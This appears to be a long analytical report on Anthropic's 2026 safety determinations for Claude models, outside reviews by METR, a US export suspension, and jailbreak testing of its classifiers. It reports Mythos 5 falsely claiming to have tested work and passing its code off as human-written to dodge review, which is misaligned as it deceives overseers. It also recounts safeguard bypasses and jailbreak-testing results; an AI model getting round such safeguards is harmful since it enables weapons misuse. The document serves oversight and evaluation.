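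Anthropic paused twice in four months without a binding promise, which also counts against the simplest version of the criticism, that a company without such a promise will never stop. But outsiders see only the pauses that Anthropic chooses to make. Unless a company has promised to pause under stated conditions, they can't tell when it has decided to carry on instead of pausing, because they have no conditions to check its behavior against.

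Anthropic could narrow that gap without binding itself again. Karnofsky says he has a private document describing when he thinks a unilateral pause would be a good idea, and that he may make it public. If Anthropic published similar guidance, it could still decide against a pause, but people would know when to ask for its reasons.

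## Have outside experts agreed with the safety level assigned to each Claude model?

Critics have more often attacked the evidence behind Anthropic's determinations than the determinations themselves. The hardest case is Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic placed it just below the threshold for novel weapons (CB-2) while admitting that it could help a well-funded group develop one. The US government forced the model offline three days after its release, but the government's stated reasons were unrelated to the CB-2 judgement.

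A determination today is a finding about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, not a level assigned to the model.

### How Anthropic reaches a determination

Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is for the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions and goes only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how the company assessed both.

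Anthropic staff test several training snapshots of a model, including a "helpful-only" version that hasn't had the usual training to refuse, so that refusals don't hide the model's capabilities. The staff combine automated tests with trials on human participants and the opinions of outside experts. Anthropic's specialists write up the results, and colleagues comment on them. The Responsible Scaling Officer then decides what the new model means for the company's existing risk assessment. The officer and the chief executive both approve the broader Risk Reports and any release plans that follow from them.

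Some tests can only rule a capability out, because they measure a skill that a dangerous model would need but that proves little by itself. Anthropic calls one of its biology tests, on designing RNA sequences, "necessary but insufficient." Confirming a capability would require a test so close to the real task that success left little doubt, which for a novel weapon would mean developing one. A LessWrong essay, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, points out that this would be highly unethical, so every available test measures a substitute for the capability the threshold describes.

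Rule-out tests were more useful when models failed them. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a set of virology questions with images, while human experts averaged 0.221. On two long tasks about obtaining a pathogen, it scored 0.77 and 0.91, against a warning mark of 0.80. It did worse at designing DNA that would get past gene-synthesis companies' checks, producing workable designs for 2 of 10 pathogens when Anthropic's lower level of concern required all ten.

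Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold for known weapons (CB-1), so it treated the model as having crossed it. It said it would do this unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. It was less cautious about novel weapons, where it weighed the evidence, called the model "near the border", and concluded that it had not crossed the threshold. Version 2 of the policy required Anthropic to show that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold, and a model near the border would have failed that test.

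### The main determinations

| Model | Anthropic's determination | Outside response | What the response concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus and others before May 2025 | ASL-2 | A commenter thought the five autonomy tasks for Claude 3 Opus were a poor early warning | Evidence |
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | ASL-3 as a precaution | Garrison Lovely objected that Anthropic had still not defined ASL-4 | Procedure |
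| Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | ASL-3 safeguards; 4.6 unable to do all of an entry-level researcher's work | thezvi thought Anthropic mostly relied on arguments it found reasonable | Evidence |
| Mythos Preview (2026) | CB-2 not crossed, under an older wording | The Future of Life Institute described cyber abilities that no RSP threshold covers | Scope |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2 and the research threshold | METR's tests fitted the research finding, by Anthropic's account; the LessWrong essay found CB-2 biased towards "not crossed" | Conclusion (research); evidence (CB-2) |
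| Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 (from July 2026) | Treated as CB-1, below CB-2; Opus 5 also below the research threshold | METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the research threshold by mid-July | Conclusion |
| Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Probably below the research threshold | Zinner noted that this was compatible with Anthropic's declaration that the company had met it | Conclusion |

These responses don't carry equal weight, because METR had access to unpublished data, while the LessWrong essay and thezvi's comments rely on what Anthropic published. Lovely's complaint would apply even if ASL-3 were the right level for Opus 4.

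METR's doubts come closest to a direct disagreement with one of Anthropic's conclusions, but most of METR's relevant researchers still leaned towards Anthropic's view. The two organisations were also assessing slightly different things. Anthropic found that a single model, Opus 5, was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, while METR was judging the company's pace of progress, which reflects the work of many models and people.

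### Staff opinion as evidence

To judge Opus 4.6 against the entry-level research threshold in February 2026, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff.

A good argument for asking Anthropic's researchers is that they know what the job involves and have used the model for real work over weeks, whereas a benchmark usually covers short tasks with clear answers. An outside panel would probably know less about both the job and the model.

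But the respondents work for a company whose plans depend on the answer, and they may feel the same pressure that Karnofsky described. When asked whether a model could replace a junior colleague, one might also picture the model as it is today, while another pictures the same model after three months of work on the tools around it. Colleagues also talk to each other, so ten matching answers may reflect far fewer than ten independent opinions.

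A survey like this would be more convincing if Anthropic set the question in advance, published all the first answers, and had an outsider conduct any follow-up interviews. Anthropic could also ask each person what they had seen the model fail to do, since outsiders can examine a failure more easily than an opinion.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic gave some evidence of that kind. It described five cases in which the model fell short of a competent researcher. In one, the model falsely reported that it had tested some work end to end. In another, it tried to pass its code off as a human's to avoid a second review. A manager would not want to rely on a colleague who did this, but these are failures of honesty and care more than of skill, so they are weak evidence of how much research the model could do under supervision. Five selected examples also can't show how often the model behaves this way,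 or how often humans do.

Anthropic's other evidence was a composite index of its models' abilities. If AI were increasingly speeding up its own development, each new model should be further ahead of the historical trend than the last. Mythos 5 was ahead of the trend by about as much as Mythos Preview. This is better evidence than a survey because it depends less on opinion, though two models from the same half-year provide little basis for measuring a change in pace.

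thezvi had expected the evidence to become less formal. He wrote in April 2026 that once models passed the tests for dangerous abilities, even Anthropic would probably "fall back upon vibes". That is too harsh a description of the Mythos 5 assessment, which contains a lot of data. But he was right that passing the tests would not settle the matter, because most of the decision about CB-2 came down to judgement.

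### The evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2

The evidence that worried Anthropic most came from an exercise in plant biology. Six PhD biologists each worked with an expert in using language models. They had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered version of rice blast, a crop disease. Three were specialists in plant disease, including two of the world's leading experts on rice blast, and the other three were general microbiologists.

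Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, which is close to what the threshold describes.

However, the sample was only six teams. If specialists and generalists were equally good with the model's help, generalist teams would take the top two places by chance one time in five. The result is consistent with Anthropic's interpretation, but it doesn't prove that the specialists' advantage had disappeared entirely. All the teams had access to the model, so the exercise didn't measure how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

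The expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, or 72.5 on average. The teams did it in two days, about 36 times as fast. If the graders were counting one person's working days, the speedup is about 18 times, because each team had two people. Either would be a huge gain for a weapons programme, but both depend on the graders' estimate rather than a measured baseline.

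Anthropic also ran two tests with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, using unpublished data that Mythos 5 could not have memorised. In the RNA test, the model had to predict from a small set of measurements which sequences would perform well, then design better ones. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5 did better than 90% of them at prediction, and one of its eight attempts produced a better design than the best human's.

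In the other test, models had to predict which of 1,000 altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly. Some versions of the test included training data from a different strain, which could mislead a careless analyst. Several earlier models did worse with this data than without it, while Mythos 5 performed about the same either way. Anthropic read this as a sign of better scientific judgement. No humans took the test, so it compares Mythos 5 only with other software.

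The experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model were also impressed. Several said it had done work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant. Chemists rated its help higher than biologists typically did and thought it came close to world-leading expertise in a few areas.

### The evidence that it had not

In a trial on catastrophic biological scenarios, five teams of three used the model to write attack plans. They said it gave them moderate to high help with most steps, but every plan had critical gaps.

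Anthropic regarded two weaknesses as the most disqualifying. The model was good at combining and extending published knowledge but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It also had poor strategic judgement. It would carry out plans despite having identified flaws in them, and it often produced optimistic designs that experts then made it revise.

How much these weaknesses matter depends on who is using the model. Anthropic noted that participants needed their own expertise to separate the model's promising ideas from speculation, and that getting its best scientific work took both scientific skill and experience with language models. Those are serious obstacles for a lone amateur, but the well-funded team that CB-2 describes has some of that expertise and could hire more. The stronger version of Anthropic's argument is that such a team would still lack a top specialist's sense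 of which approach will work, and that the model didn't reliably supply it.

Anthropic also gave less weight to good test results because AI tends to do worse in real settings than on well-defined tasks. It knew this mainly from software engineering and assumed the same was true in biology. The assumption is reasonable, but it makes any test result weaker evidence that a model has crossed the threshold.

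Some of the testing may have understated the model's abilities. The helpful-only version considered refusing or holding back on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic thought this made no significant difference. The company also expected that better tools and prompts, which an attacker could develop too, could probably fix some of the errors that reviewers found, such as invented citations and forgetting constraints during long sessions.

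Nobody tested the model's designs in a laboratory before its release, so Anthropic couldn't tell whether they would work. The safety level it assigned could therefore have been too high or too low.

### How a model can be a serious help and still be below the threshold

Anthropic wrote that an unsafeguarded Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is consistent with its finding on CB-2, which requires a model to stand in for a scarce specialist across the whole process. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 might now do this in a few areas, but not across most of the work.

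A model can greatly increase the danger and still be below CB-2, because it can help a team without replacing the specialists the team needs. As an invented example, suppose a weapon requires five steps and a team has an independent 50% chance of succeeding at each. Its overall chance is about 3% (0.5⁵). If a model raises the chance to 90% on four of the steps and does nothing for the fifth, the overall chance becomes about 33% (0.9⁴ × 0.5). The team is about ten times as likely to succeed, but the model would be below CB-2 because the team could still need a specialist for the fifth step.

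The distinction would have been harder to draw before the May revision, because Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 nearly repeats the old wording about significant help. *CB Threat Models*, an outsider's summary of the assessment of Mythos Preview, reproduces that wording. Mythos 5 might have stayed below the old threshold too, but Anthropic would have had to base its argument on the severity of the harm.

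The LessWrong essay makes the most direct criticism of the CB-2 decision. It argues that a company needs evidence covering nearly the whole process of making a weapon to find that a model has crossed the threshold, but can find that it hasn't by pointing to one missing or uncertain step. Because nobody can ethically test the whole process, partial evidence will nearly always look suggestive but insufficient. According to the essay, this can happen without bad faith. The essay doesn't claim that Anthropic reached the wrong answer about Mythos 5.

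As a remedy, the author proposes warning levels below the main threshold. A company would tie them to things it can measure, such as how long a team takes to finish a task with the model's help or how often an expert has to correct the model. It would commit to these levels before seeing the results, and partial evidence would then count in favour of more protection. The author admits lacking the expertise to set the levels.

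Anthropic could have used its existing results to set a trigger in advance, for example by promising to add safeguards if generalists matched specialists in an exercise like the one on rice blast. With only six teams, such a trigger would produce many false alarms and misses, so the company would need larger trials. Those are expensive and slow, but the alternative is to interpret each small trial after the fact, when the model is ready for release.

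### What the CB-2 verdict changed

The decision made less practical difference than it seems, because Anthropic added protections anyway. Fable 5 has extra classifiers for advanced biology, which pass restricted questions to an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8. Vetted researchers can apply for access to Fable 5's full abilities in this area. These measures are much of what Anthropic promises in its policy for a model that has crossed CB-2.

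Some users thought the new protections went too far. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi complained that the range of biology questions that triggered a switch to the weaker model was sometimes "comically" broad. His complaint was about the protections and doesn't bear on whether the model was dangerous.

The stricter standard that Anthropic recommends to the industry, which covers theft of the weights, would have made it more awkward to find that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold. If Anthropic had declared the threshold crossed, its next Risk Report would have had to address whether it was meeting that standard. Anthropic conceded that a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities. It didn't think such states were making this a priority, or that its model was at greater risk than others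 on the market.

This gives Anthropic an incentive to find that the threshold was not crossed, though it doesn't show that the incentive affected the decision. The company published the evidence against its conclusion in enough detail for outsiders to argue for the opposite one. It also said that the risk of catastrophe from novel weapons was low but higher than for any previous model. A reader could think Anthropic was wrong about the threshold and still agree with almost everything else it wrote about the danger.

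### Why did the US government suspend Fable 5?

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, and Fortune (2026) reported that this included Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

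Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy its models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. The letter apparently did not support this claim, since News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions.

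Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains more specifically that the order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) likewise reports that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models.

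Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed nothing unusual. It found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

The government lifted the order in two stages. On 26 June it let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. In the letter allowing this, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. On 30 June the government withdrew the remaining controls, again citing an evaluation of diversion risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.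 Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

The suspension didn't contradict Anthropic's findings under the RSP. The reported grounds were foreign intelligence use and a cyber jailbreak. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and the reported grounds didn't involve biological weapons or automated research. Neither the order nor the models' return shows whether Anthropic judged CB-2 correctly.

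The order did challenge another of Anthropic's claims, that Fable 5's cyber safeguards were extremely difficult to break, but the government's view of them is hard to establish. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, describing both the old safeguards and the new ones. teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* quotes an unnamed person close to Anthropic who said that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it, which would mean the government changed its mind within three days.

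Politics may have influenced the order. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. That history gives critics of the order a reason to doubt its stated purpose, but it isn't evidence of what Lutnick was thinking.

The government also did little to show that it had made a careful technical judgement. The Harvard Law Review found it odd that the department had relied on a rule about military intelligence users. Rep. Liccardo's office asked for the factual basis of the order and an explanation of the technical evaluation in its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency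 review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

SecureBio, which built some of the biology tests that Anthropic uses, thinks the episode showed how few institutions exist to make such decisions deliberately and explain them. Its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* warns that a model with dangerous biological abilities could provoke the same improvised reaction. SecureBio thinks that would be far more dangerous than in the cyber case, because biological risks are harder to observe and measure.

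## What have reviewers with access to unpublished evidence concluded?

Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR published reviews of three Anthropic risk assessments after seeing unpublished evidence. It agreed with the main conclusion each time. In the third, it thought Anthropic's evidence was too weak to support the conclusion, and agreed only because of what it knew from elsewhere. Its review of the August 2026 Risk Report was less reassuring. Anthropic's current rules would not have required any of these reviews, because the company had not yet found that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research.

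### When does the policy require a review?

Under v3.4, Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic has judged it to be past the research threshold.

| | Public version not significantly redacted | Public version significantly redacted |
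|---|---|---|
| No highly capable model covered | Optional | Optional |
| Highly capable model covered | Optional | Compulsory |

A report counts as significantly redacted if readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets this definition. But the other condition depends on Anthropic's own conclusion about its model.

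Since v3.2, the Trust has had the power to request a review of all or part of any Risk Report, even if neither condition holds. The policy allows such a review to be private, so the public might learn nothing from it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article on the August 2026 report, noted that the Trust had not asked for an outside audit.

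Anthropic picks the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve them. Reviewers must have no financial or close personal ties to the company, understand how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, and have good reason to be candid. For example, Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on continued work with AI companies. This is a low bar because, read literally, it would admit a team that got nine-tenths of its income from those companies.

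Reviewers receive the report with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights. Anthropic may split the sections among several reviewers. It asks them to publish comments within 30 days on the quality of the evidence and reasoning, any disagreements, ways to reduce the risk, and whether the redactions are reasonable. They can't reveal confidential information, but they may publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

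The timing limits what a review can change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board and the Trust, and the reviewers get it within a week of that approval. A reviewer who takes the full 30 days could therefore finish about five weeks after the executives approved it. Anthropic says it usually seeks some outside feedback earlier, and that it will try to have full reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

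### The four METR reviews

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the first of these assessments as practice for possible future duties under the RSP. The assessment covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the models themselves that could contribute to a later catastrophe. METR then reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, and later the automated-research sections of the February and August 2026 Risk Reports.

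| Assessment | METR's review | Unpublished evidence | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | 20 August to 28 October 2025 (69 days) | Unredacted report, internal review, test data, written answers, one interview | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | 11 February to 12 March 2026 (29 days) | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" |
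| Automated research, February 2026 report | 6 March to 8 May 2026 (63 days) | Survey questions, results of internal monitoring, material from the previous review | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
| Automated research, August 2026 report | Published in November 2026 | Private version of the report and much other internal data | Plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, though most researchers leaned against it |

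The day counts run from the official start of each review to publication, so they include time spent waiting for answers and for Anthropic to check the text. Only one of the first three reviews would have met the 30-day target. The slower ones risked being outdated by new models before publication. METR's review of the February report, for example, doesn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which was more capable than Opus 4.6 and already existed when METR finished writing.

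### What METR found by asking questions

In 2025, besides reading the reports, METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions that METR's own conclusions would depend on, such as whether Anthropic had withheld anything important about what the model could do. It then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to find out whether their accounts matched. The *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) states that METR managed to interview only one such employee, whose account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's.

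The checklist was useful. Anthropic first answered that a certain kind of training pressure on the model had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's account contains no sign that the first answer was deliberately wrong, but Anthropic might not have caught the mistake if METR hadn't asked.

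Private information also helped METR test Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to behave dramatically worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, because the two models were similar enough. After learning how their training differed, METR thought the changes were too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to offer much reassurance. An outsider could have questioned the argument but couldn't have known how large the changes were.

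In the same review, Anthropic told METR privately that one set of experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated what Opus 4.6 could do. That made METR slightly less worried about the result but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute went into the 2025 models, although it considered those estimates material to its assessment.

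### Objections to the sabotage reports

METR calls an issue "significant" if it creates real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion, and "critical" if it would make METR disagree with that conclusion. METR found no critical issues in its first three reviews.

In 2025, METR mostly agreed with two of the three general claims in Anthropic's argument and fully agreed with the third. It thought Anthropic was somewhat overconfident about how reliably its tests would reveal bad intentions in a model, but judged the overall risk to be low, partly because the models' abilities were limited.

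That reason was weaker for Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR made two major objections. It doubted that Anthropic's assessment of the model's behaviour was sensitive enough, noting that it had missed some minor misbehaviour. It also found very little evidence of the upper limit of what the model could do unaided. Of the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considered, METR fully agreed that five contributed little risk and mostly agreed about the other three. METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

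Anthropic responded to both reviews by revising its reports. A draft of the 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic (2025) confirms that it made some of its later edits in response to the reviews. For Opus 4.6, its revisions led METR to withdraw two significant issues and six minor ones. METR published its assessments of both the original and the revised report on Opus 4.6, and recommended that people read the first assessment.

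### The survey of 16 employees

The February 2026 Risk Report argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low because Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The model had passed most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have looked the same whether all 16 people thought the chance was 40% or 1%. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

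The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic told staff that the survey was one of its main ways of ruling the higher safety level in or out, and asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work, because of its own experiments with software developers.

Five people initially gave a higher answer than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant. Four settled on the lowest answer, and the fifth never directly answered the question. Anthropic counted the fifth as a "no" and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) classed this miscount as a significant issue in its original review.

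The accurate result was 15 out of 16, which makes little difference. Anthropic's choice of whom to contact matters more. Some of the 11 people who gave the lowest answer may also have misread the question, but Anthropic didn't check, so its follow-up could correct only mistakes that overstated the model's capability. METR saw summaries of the conversations, but not the conversations themselves, and found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

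METR's broader objection was that even if a model couldn't replace researchers completely, it might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the direction. AI progress could then speed up enormously, with many of the same dangers, so showing that full automation was still out of reach did not establish that the risk was very low.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It was persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use exists only after a release, so it can't help anyone decide whether to release a model, and it will never exist for a model that a company uses only internally. Anthropic disclosed one such model, Model 2, in its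 August report.

Anthropic agreed to correct the miscount, and METR dropped that issue from an updated version of its review. The other flaws were in the survey's design, so rewriting the report couldn't fix them. Anthropic had also given METR examples of Opus 4.6's mistakes and figures from an index of its models' abilities, which METR found more useful. By June, Anthropic was publishing both kinds of evidence in its assessment of Mythos 5.

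### From a veto to redactions

Anthropic could redact sensitive details from both of METR's early 2026 reviews or veto their publication. It used neither power on the February review. For the Opus 4.6 review, it had METR reword one minor point to reveal less about the model's training. The change didn't affect any major conclusion.

Anthropic could not easily have hidden a veto, because it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, and people would have asked why METR then went silent. Still, METR wanted to limit Anthropic's control to redactions. In October 2026, after Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators, METR gained employee-level access, and Anthropic had no veto under that arrangement.

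However, the public can check less of the reasoning than before. Anthropic made five redactions to its Opus 4.6 report, and METR said they had little influence on its conclusions. But the redactions to METR's October assessment covered most of its best evidence.

SecureBio, which has also reported on one of Anthropic's Risk Reports, has published rules for its independence. It accepts money from some companies to cover testing costs, but never on terms that depend on the results, and it discloses whether it was paid. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable findings. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, which is hard to reconcile with these rules unless Anthropic withholds approval only to protect confidential information.

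### Was there "no independent audit"?

A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute complained of "no independent audit and minimal external footprint", based on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. METR had published three detailed reviews by then, so "minimal external footprint" was unfair for sabotage and automated research.

The first half of the complaint is easier to defend. An auditor normally decides what to examine, whereas METR was mostly assessing an argument that Anthropic had written. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came closer to an audit, because METR made its own assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic and three other companies.

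METR also left large parts of the policy unexamined. It didn't review the chapters on chemical and biological weapons in the February report, and it noted that it lacked the expertise to judge whether AI would automate research in those fields later than in METR's own. In August it again reviewed only the report's section on automated research. The Next Web thought the most serious disclosure in that report was that Anthropic had left its filters for chemical and biological weapons off for some contractors for 11 months.

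The annual compliance review that Anthropic promises in its policy wouldn't fill these gaps, because it covers only procedure. It would catch a missed testing deadline but wouldn't assess whether 16 employees' opinions were good evidence. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the results, and its detailed independence rules apply only to reviewers of Risk Reports.

### How much is a favourable review worth?

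A favourable review is good evidence that the public version of a report doesn't misrepresent the private one. In 2025 METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction and that the reasons it gave were accurate, which only someone who has seen both versions can check.

It is much weaker evidence that the company has supplied everything relevant. METR found several errors by asking about them, but it couldn't ask about problems it had no reason to suspect. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi admits he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports at first. He found the August one moderately reassuring because Anthropic had volunteered so much alarming information, but only on the assumption that it wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it". METR's embedded staff can test that assumption better than a reviewer who depends on documents the company sends.

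A company that chooses its own reviewer may also be able to pick a lenient one. Suppose that a report is badly flawed, and that each of five possible reviewers has an independent 40% chance of approving it anyway. A company that chose among them at random would get approval 40% of the time, but one that could predict their opinions could get it 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵), because it would need only one of the five to approve. Anthropic doesn't appear to have done this, since it kept returning to a reviewer that had criticised its work in public.

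METR's criticisms are stronger evidence than its agreement, because a reviewer that depends on a company for access has an incentive to be agreeable. In early 2026, Anthropic could have blocked anything it disliked, yet METR still told the public that a central piece of Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. The Trust could make METR's agreement more convincing too by choosing the reviewer itself, instead of approving the company's choice, and by asking for the review before the executives decide.

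## Have the misuse safeguards held up in outside testing?

Outside testers have repeatedly found ways past Anthropic's safeguards against weapons misuse, though jailbreaking the best-defended models now takes experts hours instead of minutes. Anthropic never promised that nobody would get past the safeguards. In the worst known failure, which involved no jailbreak, some contractors used Claude for 11 months without its weapons filters.

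### The standard in 2025 and now

The main safeguards are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen prompts and answers. Anthropic designed the answer classifier to score a reply while Claude is still writing it, so the check adds little delay.

Anthropic expects that someone without expertise would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. A jailbreak that works only once wouldn't provide that much help, so the company worries most about universal jailbreaks. When it activated ASL-3 in May 2025, Anthropic said it wasn't trying to stop narrower jailbreaks and expected people to find new ones. It concedes that an attacker might get a useful plan in one short session, in which case the safeguards would offer less protection.

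Version 2.2 of the policy, then in force, required the safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Testing had to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently, and Anthropic had to fix any breach promptly. The policy set no pass mark for the tests because, according to a footnote, a sensible one would depend on how well Anthropic could detect and repair jailbreaks.

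In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic chose a milder reading, under which it had to identify the most likely routes to a weapon and put "significant obstacles" in the way. It acknowledged that stricter readings were possible. It also forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, and outsiders could hold it to that forecast.

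That forecast allows for roughly 37 to 73 days a year. If those days were scattered, the gaps between them would keep interrupting a project that needed steady help. But 37 days in a row might be enough for a novice who needed only a few weeks of guidance.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, but gives no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. To show that the company had broken this promise, someone would have to attack the old and new classifiers in the same way and find the new ones weaker. A successful attack on the new ones alone wouldn't be enough. It is also uncertain how robust the first classifiers were, because the largest published tests were of prototypes. Anthropic warned in 2025 that the classifiers it deployed might be easier to break because they were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests.

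### What the testers found

Most of the results below come from Anthropic's own accounts. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, gives the January 2026 figures, and the UK's AI Security Institute announced the February 2026 result.

| What people tested | Testers and effort | Universal jailbreak found? |
|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | 405 invited testers, over 3,000 hours | No |
| Prototype in a public challenge | 339 people got past the first of eight questions | Yes, by four people |
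| Classifiers in service, May 2025 to February 2026 | Over 100 bounty hunters a month, for up to $45,000 a find, and other outside testers | Yes, a limited number |
| Newer classifiers, by January 2026 | Over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts | No, but narrower ones |
| The best-defended systems, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | US and UK governments, private organisations and Anthropic staff, thousands of hours | No |

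A clean result can go out of date quickly, as the January and February rows suggest. It is also weaker evidence than the number of hours implies. If testers find no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours, the true rate could still be as high as about one per 570 hours, by a standard rule of thumb. That is about 14 weeks of full-time work for one person.

In the public challenge, the four successful testers each spent at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Anthropic used the 50-hour figure to calculate that its top bounty, then $26,000, was worth $520 an hour. But that average leaves out everyone who failed. If the other 335 people had spent five hours each, testers would have spent about 470 hours per jailbreak, and the bounty would have been worth about $55 an hour before any smaller payments for partial success. Including the failed attempts makes the classifiers look stronger and the bounty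 less attractive to skilled testers.

The UK institute has the best evidence on how the difficulty of jailbreaking has changed. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found weaknesses in every system tested, but UKTN (2025) reported that the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Xander Davies said the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. One model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Davies credits the improvement to companies' effort and investment, and says that more capable models aren't automatically harder to break.

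These figures cover several companies' models, so they don't measure Anthropic's safeguards alone. They are also hard to compare with the 33 hours in the public challenge, because government testers are specialists with deeper access, and most attackers would lack both the expertise and the access. Anthropic found that the deeper access made the government testing more effective.

Expert hours may soon be a poor measure anyway. For its Roadmap goal on finding jailbreaks, Anthropic built an automated attacker and compared its results with submissions to the bounties the company ran between April and September 2026. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the software beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months. The software should help Anthropic find weaknesses first,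 but a well-funded attacker might be able to build something similar.

### Disagreements about severity

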